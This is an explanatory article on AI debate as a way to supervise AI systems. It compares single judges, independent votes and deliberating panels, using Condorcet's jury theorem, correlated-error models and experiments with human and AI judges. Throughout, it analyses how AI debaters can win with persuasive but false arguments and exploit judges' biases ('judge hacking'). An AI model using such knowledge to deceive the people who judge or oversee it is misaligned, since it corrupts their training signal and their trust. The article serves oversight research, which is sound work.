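# Who should judge AI debates: one person, independent voters or a deliberating panel

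## AI debate and the three ways to organise its judges

AI debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of human ratings. Developers teach AI systems what people want partly by asking people to rate the systems' behaviour, but ratings stop helping once the behaviour is too complicated for the rater to follow. If an opponent looks for flaws, the rater only has to recognise the ones the opponent finds.

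One person can judge a debate, or several people can read the same debate and vote, either independently or after discussing it. It is an open question which arrangement is least likely to reward a false answer. The choice matters because the verdict can be used to train the AI debaters.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters often instead assign the true answer to one debater (the honest debater) and the false answer to the other, so that they can count how often the honest debater wins. They also need to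 make the debaters better informed than the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, and asked the judge a comprehension question about it.

The verdict can also serve as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems. In one role, "Alice", the model wrote a solution, and in the other, "Bob", it critiqued that solution. A weaker model then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers sampled this judge eight times and rewarded each role with its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight for Alice meant 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. Training then made whatever had earned reward more likely to recur.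 Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post of the same title, explain that only Alice's first answer survives into the deployed system; the rest of the debate exists to make the reward accurate. A wrong verdict in training therefore affects later answers too, because it reinforces the argument that won. A debater can also learn to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking.

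Debate depends on a claim central to Irving and his co-authors' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers lie below one million, a total the judge cannot check. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

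In the same paper, Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They consider a judge who can run only quick checks, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one AI supplies a solution to check, the judge can settle those in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly over enough rounds, the judge can settle those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The judge in the proof never errs, and they say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge is a matter for experiment.

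### Where a judge can go wrong

An invented debate about which of two hospitals, North or South, is safer for a certain operation shows the difficulty. Both debaters quote truthfully from the hospitals' records, which the judge has never seen. The debater for South opens by saying that 953 of South's 1,000 patients survived, compared with only 909 of North's 1,000. The debater for North answers that North takes harder cases, since 900 of its patients arrived gravely ill, compared with 100 of South's.

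| | Gravely ill patients who survived | Other patients who survived | All patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 810 of 900 (90%) | 99 of 100 (99%) | 909 of 1,000 (90.9%) |
| South | 80 of 100 (80%) | 873 of 900 (97%) | 953 of 1,000 (95.3%) |

In another reply, South's debater argues that anyone can split up figures until the loser looks like the winner, and that a family wants to know how many patients come home.

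North did better with both kinds of patient, so North is the right answer if the severity of the cases explains the difference in the totals. The argument for South is a persuasive but wrong argument, meaning one that supports a false answer and that a judge is likely to accept. It contains no false figure for the opponent to expose. The transcript includes the refutation, but it will convince only a judge who sees why the breakdown by severity matters and still remembers it after the last rebuttal.

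*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science, with human experts as debaters and a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. For the next trial, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

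Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, whether true or false, and the judge asks questions, but nobody argues back. A consultant for South would quote only the totals, and a judge who did not think to ask how ill the patients were would not find out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) saw this pattern in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* when they reviewed the errors of AI judges. When the judge heard only one side, it accepted a plausible story. With no advocate at all, the judge tried to work out the answer alone and sometimes rejected a correct one because it got a rule wrong.

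### The three formats

The formats differ in what a judge knows about the other judges at the moment of decision, and in how several answers become one.

| Format | What each judge sees before the final answer | Contact between judges | How the verdict forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | Question, both answers, transcript | None | The judge's own answer |
| Independent vote, by majority | Question, both answers, transcript | None | The answer with more votes wins |
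| Independent vote, weighted by confidence | Question, both answers, transcript | None | The answer with the larger sum of confidence wins |
| Deliberating panel, forced consensus | The same, plus the other judges' views and reasons | Discussion | The panel must agree on one answer |
| Deliberating panel, no forced consensus | The same, plus the other judges' views and reasons | Discussion | Each judge answers again; a vote after discussion can turn these answers into one verdict |

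In a confidence-weighted vote, each judge chooses one of the two answers and reports a confidence, usually from 0 to 100. The answer with the higher total confidence wins. If all the judges are equally confident, this is the same as a majority vote. Some versions rescale the reported numbers before adding them up.

Three judges hear the hospital debate. The totals mislead Ruth and Omar, who choose South with confidence 40 and 45. Ines recognises that the totals are misleading and chooses North with confidence 95. A majority vote gives the verdict to South, because Ruth and Omar made the same mistake for the same reason, and such correlated errors do not cancel in a vote. A confidence-weighted vote gives the verdict to North, by 95 to 85. Weighting corrects the error here, but it would have overturned a correct majority if Ruth and Omar had been right and Ines wrong, with the same confidences.

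The effect of a discussion on these three is harder to predict. Ines might explain the point about the gravely ill patients in a minute and persuade the others. Ines might also give way, being outnumbered on a panel that has to agree. Much of what psychologists know about juries and small groups bears on which outcome is more common.

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into one format. The eight votes in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues came from one model sampled eight times, which is closer to asking a single judge the same question repeatedly than to asking eight judges. Panels can also mix people with AI models. When judges first commit to an answer also matters for measuring the effect of discussion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked the judges in their panels for an answer and a confidence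 level before the debate, after it, and again after the discussion or vote. The second answer made it possible to tell whether the debate or the discussion had changed a judge's mind.

### Where the question comes from

Under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues raised concerns about belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion is appealing. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other debater may be unable to change the judge's mind. The proposal already suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a first remedy. It also suggested finding out who judges well and giving those people more weight.

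A year later Irving and Askell turned the worry into a research programme for social scientists. They described debate as an amplifier. Judges who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out will reach conclusions they could not have reached unaided. Judges who welcome arguments that flatter their biases will end up more biased than before. Irving and Askell expected a threshold of ability to separate the two groups, but they called this only an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on. The judging format might help people cross it, and their list of open questions includes "If individuals are insufficient judges, are teams of judges better?" The options they named were a majority vote, group discussion of the answer, peer review after the fact, and the Delphi technique, a structured way for groups to make forecasts. They also noted that, by Condorcet's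 theorem, a majority vote can amplify slightly bad judgement as readily as slightly good judgement.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up the matter in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. The open problems listed there include whether training improves when developers weight human ratings by confidence or pool the ratings of several people, and whether it helps to let raters discuss before they rate. Weighting can mean discounting the choices a rater feels unsure about, or discounting raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Another open problem is whether giving raters more time to reflect is worthwhile if it leaves fewer ratings to train on. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement and limited attention and throughput as two of the five bottlenecks in human supervision. Adding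 judges might reduce the bias but would use more of the limited attention.

For several years, experiments on AI debate did little to show whether one person, independent voters or a deliberating panel should judge, because they assigned one judge to each debate. In 2026, Carro and colleagues still described panels and votes as underexplored. Most of the relevant evidence comes from courtrooms and from laboratory experiments in which people solved problems in groups.

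### What counts as judging well

The simplest measure is overall accuracy, the share of debates in which the verdict is the true answer. Judges who already knew the answer would score well after any debate, so researchers ask them for an answer beforehand as a baseline. Accuracy also depends on whether the group or each judge is scored. Carro and colleagues scored the group's verdict for votes and forced consensus, but each judge's own final answer for deliberation without consensus. If two of three judges are right, the panel scores 100 per cent by the first method and 67 per cent by the second, so a vote can look better than a discussion just because it is scored differently.

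Accuracy also doesn't show how many judges changed their answers in each direction. A belief reversal is a judge's change from the false answer to the true one, or from the true one to the false one, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates. Suppose 50 judges in 100 are right before a debate and 60 are right after it. Ten judges may have switched to the true answer and none to the false one, or 30 may have switched to the true answer and 20 to the false one. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second group is far easier to mislead, and a debater in training would have many more successful lies to learn from.

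Accuracy on questions where the wrong side argues well deserves separate attention, because average accuracy over ordinary debates is a poor guide to how a judge will do against an AI system that is learning to beat them. Irving and Askell pointed out that in experiments with randomly chosen debaters, honesty may win only because nobody has practised lying. Irving has since discussed systematic human errors, which recur on the same sort of question, as a weak point of debate. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own results, from debaters who argued fixed, assigned statements, concern the average case and leave the worst case open. If a study does not report the hard questions separately, the nearest substitute is the accuracy of judges who started with the false belief. This substitute is imperfect because a judge can start out wrong about something that is easy to refute.

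The three formats also differ in how much human time they take. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning an advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. If reading a debate takes ten minutes, a verdict takes ten person-minutes from a single judge and thirty from three independent voters. A panel of three that then deliberates for ten minutes takes sixty, and all three have to be free at the same time. Single judges could decide six debates in the same sixty person-minutes. Irving and colleagues proposed to reduce the human time needed by training a model to predict the human verdict, so that people would judge only a fraction of the debates. A developer could then use a more time-consuming format for that fraction. The alternative is to use AI judges throughout. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this for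 long tasks, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and no person could read it in time to give a reward.

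## Condorcet's theorem and what shared mistakes do to a majority vote

The main mathematical argument for adding judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every judge is right more often than not, and one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with another's, then the majority is right more often than a single judge, and the majority of a very large group is almost never wrong. The judges of an AI debate may meet the first condition, but they cannot fully meet the second because they all read the same arguments.

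### The theorem

Suppose that k judges choose between two answers, and that k is odd, so there are no ties. Each judge is right with probability p. The chance that exactly m of them are right is C(k, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, where C(k, m) is the number of ways to pick m judges out of k. The majority is right when m is more than half of k, so its accuracy is the sum of those chances:

P(k) = Σ C(k, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, for m from (k + 1)/2 to k

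If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises slowly as the panel grows. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and its accuracy falls slowly as the panel grows.

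| Judges | Majority accuracy if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority accuracy if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

To see why, suppose two judges join a panel that has already voted. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by a single vote and both of them vote against it. This corrects a wrong verdict if they are right and overturns a correct one if they are mistaken. Corrections are more common when p is above one half, so each added pair makes the majority more likely to be right. The reverse is true when p is below one half.

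The formula also assumes that all judges are equally able. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time. A developer who knew which judge was best would do better to ask that judge alone. The formula further assumes that judges vote for the answer they believe, but jurors who think about when their vote will matter don't always do so.

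### Why a common transcript breaks independence

Judges in an independent vote have no contact, but their errors can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* describes it as a mistake to infer independent errors from a lack of contact. A secret ballot stops one voter from influencing another, but it does not remove causes that act on all of them, such as the same witness, the same training or the same overheated room. If one judge gets a case wrong, the case is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too. In the hospital debate, Ruth and Omar could have voted in different cities and still have taken the totals at face value.

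*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) contrasts two situations. In the first, each juror has a separate and independent piece of evidence about the crime, so a bigger jury brings in more information, and Condorcet's result holds. In the second, all the jurors see the same evidence and differ only in how they read it. If that evidence is misleading, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding a hundred jurors brings in no new evidence to correct it.

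Their model compares each juror with an ideal reader, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth. Each juror agrees with the ideal reader with a probability above one half, independently of the other jurors once the evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal reader approaches one, and its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if the evidence misleads in one case in ten and each juror agrees with the ideal reader 60% of the time, a single juror is right in 58% of cases, because a juror who misreads misleading evidence reaches the right answer. A majority of nine such jurors is right in 68.7% of cases, compared with 73.3% in Condorcet's model for nine independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time. No jury, however large, is right in more than 90%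 of cases.

This fits debates in which the transcript lacks some crucial fact. In the hospital debate, by contrast, the refutation is in the transcript, and an ideal reader would choose North. If judges are still more likely to choose South, they violate Dietrich and List's assumption that jurors read any given evidence correctly more often than not. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about mathematicians voting on a conjecture. Logic completely settles the answer, but a majority of any size can still be wrong if the considerations available to the voters favor the wrong answer.

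A minority of credulous judges can be enough for this to happen. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals that choose between two options, such as feeding places, by majority vote. Each animal relies either on a cue that it samples for itself or on a cue that looks the same to the whole group. In one of their cases, three quarters of the group use the private cue, which is right 55% of the time, and one quarter use the shared cue. In a large group, the animals using the private cue then contribute correct votes equal to about 41% of the total. If the shared cue is right, the other quarter also votes correctly and the group has a correct majority of about 66%. If the shared cue is wrong, the 41% are outvoted. The quarter that follows the shared cue therefore decides the outcome, and a large group is only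 as reliable as that cue. A debater's confident closing statement could have the same effect on a panel in which most judges check the argument for themselves but are right only slightly more often than chance.

### Two kinds of debate

Judges' votes can be dependent across all debates but independent among debates of the same difficulty. In an invented example, each judge is right with probability 0.70 in four fifths of debates. In the remaining fifth, the wrong side argues well and each judge is right with probability 0.35. Within each kind of debate, the judges err independently.

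If an observer knows that a debate is of the misleading kind, Omar's vote is 35% likely to be right whether or not Ruth's is. If the observer doesn't know which kind it is, Ruth's vote helps predict Omar's. When Ruth is right, the debate was probably an ordinary one, and Omar's chance of being right is 66%. When Ruth is wrong, the chance that the debate was misleading rises from 20% to 35%, and Omar's chance of being right falls to 58%. The votes are therefore independent only when the kind of debate is known. Condorcet's formula applies to each kind separately, and the overall accuracy is the weighted average. For three judges it is 0.8 × 78.4% + 0.2 × 28.2% = 68.4%.

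| Judges | Ordinary debates (four fifths) | Misleading debates (one fifth) | All debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 35.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 17.2% | 75.5% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 6.0% | 79.8% |
| 41 | 99.6% | 2.4% | 80.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Using nine judges instead of one raises overall accuracy from 63.0% to 75.5%, but on debates where the wrong side argues well, the nine are right half as often as the single judge. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. Voting makes the panel more consistent, which raises its average accuracy but makes it wrong more often on these debates.

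A misleading argument that persuades a single judge 65% of the time wins a majority of nine judges 83% of the time, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as more judges are added. Training a debater to win the majority therefore gives it more reason to use such an argument. Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded each role with its share of the votes. Under that rule, a misleading argument earns 0.65 on average however many judges vote, and more votes only make the reward less noisy.

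In the figures for all debates, 41 judges do slightly better than an infinite number. A panel of 41 already gets almost every ordinary debate right, so extra judges can improve little there. It also gets a few misleading debates right by luck, and extra judges make that less likely. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyses this two-kinds model for AI systems that ask a language model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Its formula for the best number of votes gives 41 for the figures above. Chen, Davis and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on multiple-choice questions. On high-school physics, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, with steady gains on the easy questions and steady losses on the hard ones.

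The peak has no practical importance in this example, since 80.2% and 80.0% are nearly the same, but it matters more when misleading debates are common. If half of all debates were misleading, the best panel would have seven judges and be right 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a single judge and 50% for an indefinitely large panel. Using simulations and mathematical analysis, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) similarly found in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* that moderate-sized groups often do best when easy tasks are more common than difficult ones and people beat chance on the easy tasks by more than they fall short of it on the difficult ones. The Santa Fe Institute's account of later work by Galesic and others puts the favourable size at around five to seven randomly chosen members. A small panel does best in these models because its majority verdict varies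 enough by chance to avoid some of the errors its members share, which is weak protection.

### Theorems in which accuracy levels off

Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. Judges' votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything the judges have in common, including the debate itself. But judges will do worse than chance on some debates, and for those debates the competence assumption fails. Averaged over all debates, the judges may well be competent, but their votes are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

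Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, still assume that votes are independent given the circumstances, but they require less competence. According to the encyclopedia, their condition allows judges to be worse than chance on some cases, provided that they are better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they are worse by that margin. For example, an accuracy of 55% must be at least as common as one of 45%. Majority accuracy then never falls as the panel grows, and it approaches the share of cases in which judges are better than chance, plus half the share in which they are exactly at chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann summarise this as a finding that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". In a related theorem, Krishna Ladha (1993) showed that a majority can still beat a single voter when votes depend on each other,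 if the voters are interchangeable. This means that swapping which voters cast the right and wrong votes doesn't change the probability of the pattern.

Accuracy in the two-kinds example approaches 80%, as this theorem predicts, but the example does not satisfy the theorem's condition. Judges' accuracy is 15 points below one half on the misleading fifth of debates and never exactly 15 points above it, because on ordinary debates it is 20 points above. Majority accuracy can therefore rise past 80% as judges are added and then fall back towards it. If judges were right 65% of the time on ordinary debates, the condition would hold and majority accuracy would climb steadily towards 80%. The theorem does not help with the misleading fifth in either case, because its guarantee concerns the average over all debates. It therefore offers very little to a developer who worries mainly about successful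 deception.

The same ceiling applies when a developer samples a single AI judge repeatedly, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between such samples to differences in question difficulty. Taking more samples averages out the judge's random errors, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct.

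### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise the cost of shared mistakes in one number, the effective number of votes. It is the number of truly independent judges whose votes would carry as much information as those of the actual panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs of judges. Each judge's answer on each debate is scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Nine judges count as nine if φ is 0, as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3 if φ is 0.25, and as one if φ is 1.

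The formula comes from comparing the variance, across debates, of the share of judges who vote wrongly. For k independent judges who each err with probability ε, this variance is ε(1 − ε)/k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. If the judges' errors have correlation φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, as *SLMJury* (2026) sets out for juries of AI models. Dividing k by that factor gives the size of the independent panel with the same variance. This size approaches 1/φ as k grows, so a panel whose errors correlate at 0.25 is never equivalent to more than four independent judges, however large it is.

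Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the upper bounds on that number tend to be low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula from survey statistics to panels of AI models and finds that nine judges are worth about two independent votes.

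In the two-kinds example, φ is about 0.084, entirely because of the difference between ordinary and misleading debates. Within each kind, the errors are uncorrelated. Nine judges are then equivalent to 5.4 independent votes, and no panel is equivalent to more than about 12. A large panel in this example is wrong in every misleading debate, even though a correlation of 0.084 looks harmless and 12 independent votes sound like plenty.

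The formula cannot show this because φ is an average over all debates. Suppose that in a second set of debates, judges are right 83% of the time on one third and 53% of the time on the other two thirds. A single judge is again right 63% of the time overall, the correlation is almost the same at 0.086, and nine judges are worth 5.3 votes. But because judges are better than chance on every debate in this set, accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, whereas in the first set it levels off at 80%. With only nine judges, the panel is right less often in the second set (71.2%) than in the first (75.5%). Kaniovski (2008) addresses the general problem by calculating the highest and lowest accuracy a jury can have for a given competence and dependence. In *Odds Law* (2026), the limiting error of a large panel equals the probability that causes shared by its members push each member's chance of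 being right below one half. To estimate that probability, a researcher has to measure accuracy debate by debate, or at least separately for the debates in which the wrong side argued well.

Averaging over pairs also loses information. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. A panel of four near-copies and one outsider can have the same mean correlation as a panel of five moderately similar judges, but in the first panel the outsider is outvoted whenever the four near-copies agree with each other and not with the outsider.

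Unanimity is easy to misread for the same reason. If nine independent judges, each right 63% of the time, all choose the same answer, that answer has a 99.2% chance of being correct. In the two-kinds example, a unanimous verdict of nine is correct only 88.6% of the time, because a misleading debate can easily lead all nine judges to the wrong answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that many methods for combining AI judges' votes treat the votes as independent given the true answer, and so can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

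### What discussion could change

Discussion could still improve the result, because these calculations take each judge's accuracy as given and discussion may change it. Deliberation makes votes more alike, because judges who share their reasons then vote based on the same ones. But the Stanford Encyclopedia conjectures that deliberation usually makes individual judges more accurate, while conceding that groups also spread misleading evidence and follow bad leaders.

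Small changes in each judge's accuracy around one half have large effects on the majority's accuracy. Suppose that talking before they vote raises nine judges' individual accuracy on misleading debates from 35% to 55%, perhaps because somebody like Ines explains the trick. If their votes remain independent given the debate and the discussion, the majority's accuracy on those debates rises from 17% to 62%. Now suppose that the same habit of listening to objections lowers each judge's accuracy on ordinary debates from 70% to 60%. The majority's accuracy on those debates drops from 90% to 73%. With both changes, overall accuracy falls from 75.5% to 71.1%. A developer might accept that loss to reward fewer persuasive falsehoods.

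## Experiments in which one person judged the debate

Most of the early experiments with single judges used comprehension questions about a story of several thousand words. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had only skimmed it or not read it at all. The questions usually came from the harder part of a collection called QuALITY. Most people who had 45 seconds with the text got these questions wrong, while people with unlimited time got them right.

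### Debates about hidden stories

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the two. The arguments did not make them more accurate, although excerpts that a person had picked from the text did. Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University ran the experiment, explained that reading time stood in for expertise, since a proper reading took about 20 minutes and the group wanted judges to manage without it. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people again did about as well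 without the arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, widened the information gap between debaters and judge and let the debates run longer. The judge saw only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose and the software verified. The debaters were people, mostly from the university's debate team. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question either side, and decided whether to continue, which slightly lowered the judge's score. Judges picked the true answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 offered little new evidence from one round to the next, and it lied so unconvincingly as a consultant that judges were right more often when it defended the false answer (87%)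 than when it defended the true one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write each argument 16 times, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive version. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Experiment | Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
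|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Person | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Person | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training rewards persuasion.

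It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire for Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. AI judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Excerpts also helped in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues. These results suggest that debaters helped partly by showing the judge parts of a text that the judge could not read.

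Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of problems, using only AI judges and nine tasks with 128 questions each. In six of the tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the judge could not see the source text, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. On the text-only tasks without a hidden source, two judges of middling strength gained at most a little from debate, while the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse with debate than alone.

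The hospital debate resembles these tasks more than it resembles the story questions, because the refutation is in the transcript. The 88% accuracy on hidden stories is therefore weak evidence of how often a single judge would recognize that the argument for South is flawed.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges also have no prior beliefs about story questions, because nobody has a view on the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do have views. They selected 68 of the 650 candidates as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease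 were true before and after they questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. Researchers had checked the 121 claims against scientific articles.

Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, a smaller gain than Carro and colleagues measured for single human judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Across 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both belief groups. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. For the sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was too small to rule out chance.

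The seven points are the net effect of judges switching from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong. The published rates imply that judges who began a debate with the wrong answer switched to the right one about 45% of the time, while those who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one about 15% of the time. Among judges who were wrong at the start, 61.5% of those with initial confidence below 40 switched to the right answer, compared with 33.3% of those with confidence above 70. A single judge who is confidently wrong will therefore usually stay wrong, with no other judge to object.

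### Deferring to the stronger AI

Judges can also be biased by knowing that an AI is usually right, which gives them a reason to accept its answer before hearing any argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that this bias can make supervision look more effective than it is.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who consulted a chatbot answered exam questions better than people alone and better than the chatbot alone. In the 399 conversations about factual exam questions, people sent fewer messages when they ended up right (4.5 on average) than when they ended up wrong (5.6), and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest, whereas many readers had taken the 2022 result as a sign that people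 can get good answers out of an unreliable AI by cross-examining it. The pattern doesn't prove the new explanation, because difficult questions probably also take more messages. It did not appear on story questions, where people had no knowledge of their own to use.

This strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% right. The chatbot gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the chatbot on the rest, they get 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82% right. However, the person has caught no mistakes on the questions they could not have answered alone, which are the only ones that need debate. The advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the person knows.

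Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people it assisted were right 69% of the time. People who also read one AI-written argument for each of the two answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

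In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, learned that such answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of research questions from GPT-4. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant could have done slightly better by accepting them all without checking them.

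The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their written explanations show that they looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and counted that in its favour. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A good opponent in a debate should help by pointing out the contradiction. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several rounds, and they say their results provide little evidence about stronger procedures. But they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any such procedure had worked better than listening to a frontier model argue for the answer it chose.

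In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges to compare a lone AI consultant with a debate between two AIs. When the consultant argued for the answer it had chosen, judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second AI argued against it, judges rejected the wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On the tasks with a hidden text, where the first AI chose correctly 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. A developer who uses the verdict as a training signal might still prefer debate, because it rewards fewer of the model's own mistakes.

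In a debate, the organisers can also hide which of the two answers the AI would have given if asked directly, so the judge cannot defer to that answer.

### Questions from the judge

A single judge can steer the debate by asking questions. Irving and Askell came to value this after the informal trial in which a layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The question was whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal, meaning that an ordinary computer can quickly solve every problem that a computer that tosses coins can. The experts wrote out almost the whole debate with little input from the layperson, because they wanted to show the transcript to other judges without giving away the liar by tone of voice or hesitation.

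In the second trial, the question was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems. Solving one means finding out whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar claimed that a known quantum algorithm does this quickly. This time the judge could interrupt, and began by asking what it means to solve such a problem and what a quantum computer is. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest expert.

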